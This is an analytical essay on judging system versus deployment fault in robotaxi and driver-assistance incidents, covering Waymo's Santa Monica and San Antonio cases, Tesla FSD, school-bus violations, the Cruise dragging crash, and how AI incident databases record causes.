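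Waymo's own researchers draw the distinction that Koopman accuses the company of ignoring. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues separate the ability to avoid getting into a conflict from the ability to respond once in one, and they use NIEON to study only the response. The 14 mph figure also concerns only the response, so it cannot show that the car approached the school queue carefully.

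Waymo's speed is also a point in its favor. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the view of William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles, that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have done more harm. The table supports him, since it shows that a human driving at 25 mph, the legal limit at that spot, would have hit the girl before braking. Waymo could well be safer than the average parent driving to school, and a comparison of crash rates might show that, but a careful driver is a higher standard.

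The Waymo may have been going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone because it was still gaining speed, not because it was driving cautiously. It had just turned a corner from a stop sign, and the collision was about four car lengths up the street. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably already above 15 mph moments earlier, when it would have been inside the slower zone.

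The published numbers don't show that the car broke the 15 mph limit in the zone. If the girl came into view 7 metres before the point of impact, the car was by then about 5 metres past the end of the zone. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph in those 5 metres with ordinary acceleration, about 1.2 metres per second squared. It would then have kept to the limit, but a careful driver probably wouldn't have accelerated past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. A record of the car's speed over the last few seconds would show whether it was accelerating, holding steady or slowing down.

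### Who can check the calculation

Waymo built the reference driver, chose its settings, ran the comparison and published the result. The blog post calls NIEON a "peer-reviewed model", but peer review of a model doesn't cover the inputs for a particular crash. Waymo has published none of the details an outsider would need to reproduce the 14 mph figure: the moment from which it counted the response time, the response time it used, how hard the simulated driver braked and whether that driver tried to swerve.

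The video would answer some of these questions. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release it, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's sensors could detect her head or an opening door before she reached the gap, an attentive human might have had an earlier warning too, and the driver's reaction time should be counted from that earlier moment. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, also notes that the claim is hard to verify without the video.

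NHTSA has asked Waymo for most of the missing information, including the 30 seconds of video before contact, the reasons for the system's decisions, how Waymo maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and any simulations of the incident. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but no answers, so NHTSA may be able to check the 14 mph figure but the public cannot.

The evidence for the model in general is better. Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's software in simulations of 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury, while Waymo's software removed 93% and did better than NIEON in all 16 conflicts. SAE International published the study in April 2026, though Waymo had reported the 84% figure in 2022.

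This shows that NIEON is a demanding standard, since it would have prevented most of the serious harm in fatal crashes, but not that it correctly predicts what an attentive person would do when a child runs out. To test that, we would want to compare its predictions with recordings of drivers in the same kind of emergency, preferably recordings that Waymo had not used to fit the model. The response times do come from real drivers, which is somewhat reassuring.

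Waymo's blog post applies the model to one crash, but internally the company uses it to judge results across groups of similar scenarios. Before a new version of the software drives without a human, it must match or beat NIEON across these groups on both collisions and likely serious injuries. Waymo uses a lower threshold for counting an injury as serious when the pedestrian is a child. Kusano and colleagues explain that beating the model in every scenario would be impractical. A good or bad result in one crash is therefore weak evidence about the software.

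### "Careful and competent" in law

Lawmakers elsewhere have adopted standards that sound much like a reference driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The wording is close to the British test for careless driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a court compares the defendant with a competent and careful driver, taking into account the circumstances the defendant could be expected to be aware of.

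A school at drop-off time is surely one of those circumstances. Kusano and colleagues defend NIEON by arguing that reasonable human driving means being attentive and unimpaired, but the British test for careless driving requires more. A sober, attentive driver who passes a school queue too fast may fail that test even with excellent reactions.

The 2024 Act, however, sets a level of safety for self-driving vehicles in general, which a fleet could meet even if one of its cars drove carelessly. Koopman argues that the public will judge these cars crash by crash, and an investigator of a single collision has to do the same.

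The United Nations' rules for automated lane-keeping systems, Regulation No. 157, also refer to a "competent and careful human driver", but they go further by including two mathematical models of one. The models separate dangerous situations that such a driver could prevent from those that nobody could. One uses thresholds, such as the time left before a collision at current speeds, and the other uses fuzzy logic, which treats risk as a matter of degree.

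It is not clear that either model represents a competent and careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines both. Related research has found problems with how such models are formulated and with the data behind them. According to the survey of driver models, a careful model has to perceive risk in time. A model that responds only once the child appears does not meet that requirement.

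Regulation No. 157 would be little help with the Santa Monica collision because it covers systems for roads where pedestrians are not allowed. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving systems.

California's basic speed law applies here, while the British Act and the UN rules do not. It forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, whatever the posted limit. It covers the seconds before the girl came into view, as does NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution".

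If 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, the collision involved a system fault, even though the car then braked better than a person would have. Koopman thinks Waymo arguably should have avoided school traffic altogether, since it was already being criticized for cars that had driven past stopped school buses. The car had just dropped off its passenger, so a detour would not have delayed anyone on board. Waymo stated in its crash report that the car was inside its operational design domain, which means the company intended its system to handle a street like this one, including during school traffic.

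## San Antonio, April 2026: a robotaxi detects a flooded road and drives in

The Santa Monica dispute was about whether a Waymo should have slowed down before its sensors could detect any danger. Three months later, in San Antonio, Texas, another Waymo detected a flooded road and slowed down, but still drove into the water.

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain, a Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, the car detected water that was potentially impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt because the car was empty, but a passenger could have drowned.

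### The recall

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles running the fifth and sixth generations of its driverless system. The stated defect is that on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane it may be unable to cross.

Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so any of them might have driven into the water on that road. When a human driver does this, we learn little about what other drivers would do.

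Waymo's interim remedy, applied to the whole fleet on 20 April, narrowed the "approved scope of operation" through weather controls and map changes, to keep cars away from high-speed roads when and where they might flood. It did not change how the cars responded to water. The final remedy was still in development. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

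Passengers in San Antonio could not ride again until September. By then, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had made its alerts respond faster to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route. The software update may be all or part of the final remedy.

### How dangerous these roads are for people

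San Antonio is in Flash Flood Alley, a part of Texas where heavy rain runs quickly off thin soil and pavement into creeks that are often nearly dry. On 12 June 2025, ten months before the Waymo incident, flash floods in the city killed 13 people. Most died after the water swept more than a dozen vehicles off a road beside Loop 410 and into Beitel Creek, which flows into Salado Creek.

The site hazard is real but hard to express as a rate. The deaths happened at one crossing in one storm, and nobody seems to count the drivers who reach a flooded road and turn back.

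The fleet's record is also hard to interpret. Earlier in April, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, which makes two cars in a month from a local fleet of a few dozen. Suppose there were 50 cars and each drove as much as five ordinary ones. If a million ordinary cars got caught at the same rate per mile, floods would have trapped about 8,000 of them in April, a number residents would surely have noticed.

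But we are looking at San Antonio because of these floods, and that selection inflates the figure, as it did at the Mountain View barrier. If we divide the same two incidents by all 3,791 vehicles nationwide, the million ordinary cars would have about 106 incidents. Neither figure is very useful, because the exposure that matters is the number of times a vehicle meets a flooded road. Most of the national fleet met none that month, but a robotaxi that keeps working through a storm while residents stay home may meet many.

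### Why the human toll is not an excuse

The people who have drowned on these roads include some who never saw the water and others who saw it and took a chance, so their deaths are weak support for the defense that the software did no worse than many drivers.

Suppose 100 drivers reach a flooded road at night. Twenty don't see the water until they are in it. The other 80 see it in time, but 8 of them drive in anyway. So 28% of all the drivers end up in the water, but only 10% of those who saw it in time, and almost none of those who saw it in time and behaved sensibly. The National Weather Service has told Americans for years to turn around at a flooded road, however deep they think the water is.

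Waymo's car should be compared with the 80. Comparing it with the 28% would make allowance for the difficulty of detecting the water, which the car had already overcome. A competent driver who has seen the water in time faces little of the site's hazard.

The site's history arguably makes the car's choice worse. A car that can't estimate the water's depth has to rely on other evidence, and past deaths along a creek suggest that water across a nearby road may be deep. Waymo can add such evidence to its maps, and it changed the maps within hours of the incident.

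The better defence is that stopping can also cause harm. Heavy rain leaves shallow water on many roads, and a car that stopped for all of it would block traffic and might get hit from behind. Stopping in a bad place is already one of Waymo's more common mistakes. This may be why the defect appears on faster roads, where an unexpected stop is more dangerous, but the recall report gives no cause.

A simple rule shows how far this defence goes. If *p* is the probability that the water is impassable, the car should stop when

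**p × harm of driving into impassable water > harm of stopping needlessly**

If the harm on the left is 1,000 times the harm on the right, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 0.1%. That ratio is debatable, and it might be lower for an empty car. But the rule would have to give very little weight to drowning to justify driving into water that the system had already classed as potentially impassable.

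Slowing down was also a poor compromise unless the car used the extra time to look again and stop. Lower speed makes a collision much less harmful, but the danger in a flood comes mainly from the depth and the current. A car floats once it displaces its own weight of water. For a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres, that takes about 28 centimetres of water above the underside, whatever its speed. A strong current can push the car sideways well before then, because the tyres lose grip as the water takes some of its weight.

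The flood still matters, because the car would not have ended up in the creek if the road had been dry or had a barrier across it. The flood and the software both pass the but-for test. The human toll is a good reason for the city to fix the road, but it does not weaken Waymo's reasons to fix the car.

### Three failures and the operational design domain

A car can end up in a flood because it did not recognise the water, because it recognised the water and responded wrongly, or because somebody sent it there in weather it couldn't handle. The table compares these explanations with what is known about 20 April.

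| Failure | Evidence from San Antonio | Kind of fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the hazard | None, since the car detected the water | System | Better sensing |
| Recognising it and responding wrongly | The car slowed and drove in | System | Software that stops or turns round |
| Being sent there in such weather | The car was out in heavy rain, weeks at most after a flood stranded another Waymo | Deployment | Limits on weather and roads |

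The operational design domain helps distinguish a system fault from a deployment fault. If the domain included this road in this weather, Waymo had in effect promised that the system could handle it, so the failure is a system fault. If the domain excluded those conditions and Waymo sent the car anyway, the failure is a deployment fault.

In an intermediate case, a car sets out in acceptable weather and a storm arrives during the trip. A footnote in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which covers a different Waymo investigation, describes a Level 4 system as one expected to manage failures and come to a safe stop on its own. A car that leaves its domain should therefore stop somewhere safe. If it drives on, the fault lies with the system, not with whoever dispatched the car.

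The conditions on 20 April were apparently inside the domain. The interim remedy changed the scope "to exclude additional operating conditions", which implies that Waymo had allowed them until then. By Waymo's own standard, the car's response was therefore a system fault.

A critic could reasonably argue that the deployment was also at fault, because a company defines its own operating domain and can define it too broadly. After the first stranding, Waymo had a warning that its cars could get into trouble in San Antonio's floods, and it had a measure it could apply to the whole fleet in a day. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April and leaves out the earlier incident, so we can't tell what the company learned from it. If the first car had made the same mistake, sending others out in heavy rain looks like a deployment fault as well.

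The test is also weak because the company can redraw the domain later. If the same car drove into the same creek today, Waymo's new limits might make it a deployment fault, even though the car behaved the same way. An investigator needs the limits that applied on the day of the incident, which the company may have kept confidential.

The recall identified the defect as the car's response to flooded roads, but the interim remedy restricted deployment. In the simple model at the start, this reduced the fleet's exposure to floods and left the driver factor unchanged. Suppose the fleet would meet 20 dangerous floods a year and drive into half of them, for 10 losses. Limits that avoid 80% of the floods would cut the losses to 2. Software that stops in nine of every ten cases where the car used to drive in would cut them to 1, and both measures together would cut them to 0.2. The limits were a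 sensible first step because they were quick, but they depend on somebody predicting where the water will be. When the prediction fails, the car still responds to a flooded road as it did before.

### Atlanta and San Francisco

More Waymo cars were stranded by floods after the interim remedy. In May, a downpour trapped one in Atlanta. On 18 November 2026, several got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026).

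The Machine Record, an incident registry, has the most detail about San Francisco. The registry reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026, after robotaxis stalled, one car blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at around 11 am.

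Deployment was clearly part of the problem. Waymo knew the storm was coming and chose to run fewer cars rather than none. That may have been a reasonable bet, since people need taxis in the rain and most of the city doesn't flood, but it failed for several cars.

It is harder to say whether the software repeated its mistake. A car that stops at the edge of a flood and blocks the intersection has done roughly what the San Antonio car should have done, although it holds up the traffic behind it, while a car that drives in and stalls has repeated the mistake. News reports describe both as robotaxis stuck in a flood. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know when each car detected the water and what it did in the next few seconds.

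The answer would also show how accurately Waymo had described the defect. Waymo told reporters that the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways", according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). If the San Francisco cars drove into water on ordinary city streets, that description was too narrow.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

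The San Antonio robotaxi detected the hazard, whereas a federal inquiry into Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns a failure to recognise the hazard at all. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. However, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the problem more broadly, as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, which could also cover a car that detected the fog and drove too fast anyway.

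In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether FSD can detect that its view has degraded and alert the driver in time to respond.

A Tesla crash in fog may be partly the system's fault, even though people crash in fog and glare too. A driver squinting into the sun can at least tell that she can't see. The allegation is that FSD can lose its view of the road without detecting the loss, and so give no useful warning to the human who is supposed to take over, who may have a good view.

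Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator has linked nine incidents, one of them fatal, to the possible defect and is examining six more crashes. Tesla found that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine if the cars had had it. This is the but-for test again, changing only the software and keeping the weather the same. It suggests that the software may have been a cause of those three crashes, but it doesn't rule out the software as a cause of the other six linked incidents, because a better update might have made a difference there too.

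Operating limits help less with this kind of failure. Waymo can use weather forecasts to keep its cars off certain roads. But glare can come and go at a single bend, so a rule against driving in it works only if the car can tell when glare is impairing its cameras, which is the ability in question. The inquiry was still gathering evidence in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some of the agency's questions.

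### The same mistake at many school buses

Another inquiry, which began with one news report from Atlanta, concerns Waymo cars that passed school buses while children were getting on or off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that on 22 September 2025 a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped for a bus that was flashing its red lights, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off.

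The regulator inferred from this one incident and the fleet's mileage, then about two million miles a week, that earlier incidents were likely. It was right to expect more, as the school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented 6, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Recurrence at different places is good evidence that the place isn't the cause. An awkward bus stop, perhaps just past a bend, could explain several violations there, but not violations in two cities in different states. If the stops were to blame, violations should be concentrated at a few of them, and human drivers should also do unusually badly there. If the cause is something the fleet's cars share, violations should occur wherever those cars meet buses.

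Repeated violations alone don't rule out the possibility that stopped school buses are hard for every driver. At one stop in Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus but then passed it, and five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. But a stopped bus with flashing lights is clearly visible, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, so a system can break the law even if it does no worse than the drivers around it.

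The evidence that persuades me most, or would persuade most engineers, is the mechanism.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's account of a December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles, explains that the system is designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and move off. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release. Schools had just come back from the summer holidays, so the timing alone would be weak evidence that the release was the cause. As in San Antonio, the cars had detected the hazard and responded wrongly.

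Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date.

The fix may have helped a good deal without being enough, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the next nine months of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 72%, and the rate per mile by more if the fleet grew. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

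The incident of 12 January suggests one reason why. After the Waymo stopped, it prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A change to the prediction software would not prevent that. Recurrence can show that the cause lies in the fleet, but the fleet includes remote staff and operating rules as well as software.

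It also includes decisions about when to drive. Austin's schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November 2025, Topka, a NHTSA official, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The January incident happened at 7:55 on a Monday morning while a bus was picking up students, so Waymo was evidently still operating at those hours. If the fix was inadequate, operating then was also a deployment fault, and the schools had warned the company about it.

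## San Francisco, October 2023: how incident databases record a crash with several causes

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Cruise car looks blameless for part of this sequence and plainly at fault for another part, but AI incident databases normally record the whole crash as a single entry.

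Most of the evidence comes from a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains two reviews the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash itself. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to draw.

### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

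The table divides the crash into stages. Times run from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

| Stage | Surroundings | The Cruise car | Exponent on a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nissan hits her (2.9 seconds before) | She had crossed against the signal, at night, and oncoming traffic had stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan did not brake. | It predicted both paths but did not consider that they might collide. | Some drivers would notice and brake, and others would not. |
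| The Cruise car hits her (0) | The Nissan had thrown her into the next lane 0.78 seconds earlier. | It began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. | A reasonable driver probably could not have avoided her. |
| The Cruise car stops (1.8 seconds after) | She was under the car. | It braked hard, but a front wheel had already run over her. | No separate finding |
| The Cruise car pulls over (1.8 to 8.8 seconds after) | Nothing new happened on the road. | It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. | An attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. |

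The Nissan's driver fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian and concluded that the driver was most at fault. Koopman notes that the reviews mention no environmental factor as a contributing cause, although it was dark. The main hazard around the Cruise car was another road user, who would have endangered anyone in that lane.

### Could the Cruise car have missed her?

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough to avoid the pedestrian. She landed in the lane, 21.5 feet ahead, at that same moment, so the car would have had to respond instantly. It took about half a second to respond and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Exponent assumes a human driver would need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond at this point. Measured from when she landed, the car therefore did no worse than a person driving at the same speed,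 who would have hit her before braking.

As with the child in Santa Monica, whether a driver could have avoided the collision depends largely on when the response time starts. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. Subtracting 0.78 seconds leaves 2.1 seconds in which a driver could have responded to the first collision and still stopped in time. Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as the typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest drivers in that range would have avoided her. Drivers who responded more slowly might have hit her at a lower speed than the Cruise car did, but Exponent did not estimate that speed.

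A computer ought to respond well within 2.1 seconds. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the car might not have avoided her "even if the ADS had reacted" to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds. (Cruise blacked out large parts of the engineering review before publishing it, so there may be an explanation in the missing pages.)

The car's approach speed mattered too. When the woman first stepped into the crosswalk, the car was traveling at about 5.5 mph. It sped up to about 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived, and it kept accelerating while she stood stranded in the next lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian, and he thinks the car may have broken that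 rule.

We estimate that if the car had approached more slowly, holding 13.5 mph from the moment the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been roughly 42 feet away when she landed in front of it, rather than 21.5. A human who responded in 1.1 seconds would then have stopped in time, and so would the Cruise car with its actual response time. Some careful drivers might not have held back like that, but a pedestrian stuck in moving traffic is a good reason to.

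More broadly, Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the car as a confident machine when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, as an immature one when it loses track of her, and as a human driver when it brakes too late. Each comparison may be defensible, but together they excuse nearly everything the car did before it hit her.

### Why it drove on

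The last stage is much easier to judge. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it began to lose her about a second after the Nissan hit her. Because it had the wrong position for her at the moment of impact, it classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas a correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop.

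The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it started moving again to find a better place to stop. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time. The car stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

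Exponent calls the misread collision the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. The two seem equal under the but-for test, since correcting either would apparently have kept the car still. The Nissan's driver was also a but-for cause, because without the first collision nobody would have been under the car. Quinn Emanuel correctly makes that point about the whole accident, but it does not weaken the case against the software.

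Exponent also found no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman. As with Autopilot at the Mountain View barrier, the system may have worked as its designers intended. But driving on was a system fault by the standard of an attentive human, which Exponent itself applies. Cruise's remedy matches that judgment. In November 2023, the company recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would keep them stationary after a similar crash (Fortune, 2023).

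The fault may also have stemmed from a poor decision by Cruise. Its contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and could see and hear what had happened. If the car had been designed to wait for them, a person could have told it to stay put. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the city kept criticizing the company for stranded robotaxis, though the reviews don't establish that.

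### The part that Cruise left out

Cruise's first accounts covered the stages of the crash in which its car looked best. At 12:16 am, less than three hours after the crash, its communications staff drafted a talking point for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff did not yet know about the dragging. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan.

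At 3:45 am a Cruise engineer told colleagues on the company's messaging system that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise still kept showing reporters a video that ended before the dragging.

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video to regulators and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel concluded that in three of the meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. City officials did see the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

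Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports under the Standing General Order also omitted the dragging, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. Koopman notes that a paralegal drafted the one-day report and two senior staff, one of them a lawyer, approved its wording. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report on 2 November, after the state had suspended Cruise's permits.

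Other penalties followed:

- California's utilities commission fined the company $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports.
- The US Justice Department, which was already looking into Cruise in January 2024 according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), obtained a $500,000 criminal fine that November.

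To resolve the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had earlier found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company cut 24% of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Neither of the first two federal reports on this crash includes the stage with the clearest system fault. Both describe a human driver in a Nissan hitting a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi that braked but could not stop in time. A researcher coding the crash from either report would probably name the Nissan's driver as the primary contributor and conclude that the software should brake a little sooner. A researcher who removed duplicates by keeping the earliest version of each report would still make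 this mistake.

We know about this omission because there was a video, the injuries were severe, and firefighters had found the woman pinned under the car. Nobody can say how many reports of milder crashes have a similar gap. Redactions also weaken the companies' narratives, but readers can at least see them, while an account that ends too early looks complete.

### One entry for the whole crash

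A database built on news reports and public documents depends less on the operator. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive supported by volunteers. It held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Its rules are in a guide for editors, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

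Editors admit an event if it is specific, involves an identifiable AI system that played a causal role, resulted in harm or a near miss, and has at least one adequate source. To judge the causal role, they again use the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. The system "need not be the sole or dominant cause", and admitting an event is not a finding of a defect or of legal fault.

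The dragging easily passes the counterfactual test, but the first impact is harder to judge because the result depends on what we imagine in place of the system. If the lane had been empty, the woman would have landed on the road without being run over. If a person had been driving a car in the same position, Exponent thinks she would probably have been hit anyway. Atherton and McGregor avoid this difficulty by treating any collision of an automated vehicle as ordinarily an incident. That rule is sensible for an archive, but it means we can infer almost nothing about fault from a listing.

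Editors then decide where one incident ends and another begins. By default, they group reports of the same event into one incident, along with later lawsuits, recalls and investigations. They may list a separate event as a "variant" of the first if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. Editors can depart from these defaults and must use judgment about campaigns and long-running harms, so the number of incidents depends partly on their decisions.

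The AI Incident Database lists the Cruise crash as *Incident 726*, with four press reports attached. The description opens with the settlement, in which Cruise paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, but it also mentions that a human-driven car hit her first. The structured fields list Cruise as developer and deployer and an unnamed pedestrian as the person harmed. They omit the other driver, so anyone who downloads only the fields won't learn that another car was involved.

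The crash may also appear a second time in the AI Incident Database. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and it released the documents the next day. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had received two reports of pedestrian injuries. The database's *Incident 596* covers this investigation, is dated to the day it became public, and mentions "one severe injury incident" without identifying it. If that was the crash of 2 October, a simple count of Cruise's incidents includes it twice. Under the current guide, an investigation of a known event would normally go into the existing entry, though this one covered a pattern of behaviour rather than a single crash.

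### Which fields record a cause

Outside groups contribute classification schemes to the AI Incident Database, whose *List of taxonomies* shows three in use. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), concentrates on technical causes. The third comes from the AI Risk Repository at MIT.

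| | CSET | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the harm | Likely technical causes | Main cause: human, AI or other |
| **Technical failure** | No separate field | Known and potential failures | A broad category of risk |
| **Surroundings** | City, state and country, plus any abnormal operating conditions | None | None |
| **Confidence** | "Maybe" as an answer | "Known" or "potential", with supporting text | A score in MIT's own tracker |

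CSET's scheme comes closest to recording conditions at the site, with a field for abnormal or atypical operating conditions. According to the definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, this field is "most often blank", which is understandable because news stories seldom describe the lighting or the road markings. A blank field therefore doesn't show that conditions were normal.

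The question about causation allows only yes, no or maybe. An annotator should answer yes if the technology was involved, its behaviour can be linked to the harm, and the harm might not have happened had it acted differently. For the Cruise crash the answer is surely yes. It would also be yes if a robotaxi alone had caused a crash, so the answer doesn't show whether the technology was the sole cause or one of several.

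GMF has the most careful treatment of uncertainty. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators mark a technical failure as known if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and as potential if it probably did, and they attach the text that supports the label. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a system faced a situation its training had not prepared it for. That could describe the software's handling of a pedestrian thrown from another car. The label does not specify whether the situation was so strange that any driver would have failed, or ordinary enough that the developers should have planned for it.

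Of the three schemes, only MIT's has been applied to Incident 726. It lists "AI" as the main cause, "unintentional" as the intent, and a lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk. That is right for the dragging, but the main cause of the first impact was probably the Nissan's driver. A scheme with only one field for the main cause of each incident cannot record both. Giving each stage its own row would solve the problem, though it would take editors much longer.

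A newer CSET classification, described in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents by how the harm came about. It separates failures of the AI itself from failures of human oversight and from "integration harm", which comes from putting a system into an unsuitable setting. Integration harm is close to a deployment fault. The category would be useful for the San Antonio flood, where both the software and the decision to operate in heavy rain were in question, if annotators could choose more than one mechanism.

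### No miles and no site history

None of these fields measures exposure. The AI Incident Database's explanation of the project cites a figure that does account for it, the 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The database's records have no equivalent of the passenger mile, and Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as safety rates without one.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 annotated incidents in information and communication and 28 in transport and storage. These totals can't be used to compare how dangerous AI is in the two sectors, because nobody has counted the opportunities for harm in either. The totals also depend on how harm is defined. Only 21 of the 28 transport incidents meet CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

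Cruise's mileage gives a rough denominator for an injury rate. Quinn Emanuel describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Two weeks after the crash, however, NHTSA had two reports of pedestrian injuries. Perhaps both reports concerned this crash, or the company and the agency were counting different things. With so few events, counting two injuries instead of one doubles the rate.

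The missing site history is a deeper problem because it follows from the archive's purpose. A database of AI incidents leaves out crashes that involve no AI. The AI Incident Database's *Report 216* is the safety board's preliminary report on the Mountain View crash, and editors filed it in a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes. The collection shows that Autopilot has crashed in many places, but it leaves out other drivers who hit the same barrier unless a report happens to mention one, as this report mentions the Prius. The archive is therefore much better at showing that a system fails repeatedly than at showing that a place is dangerous.

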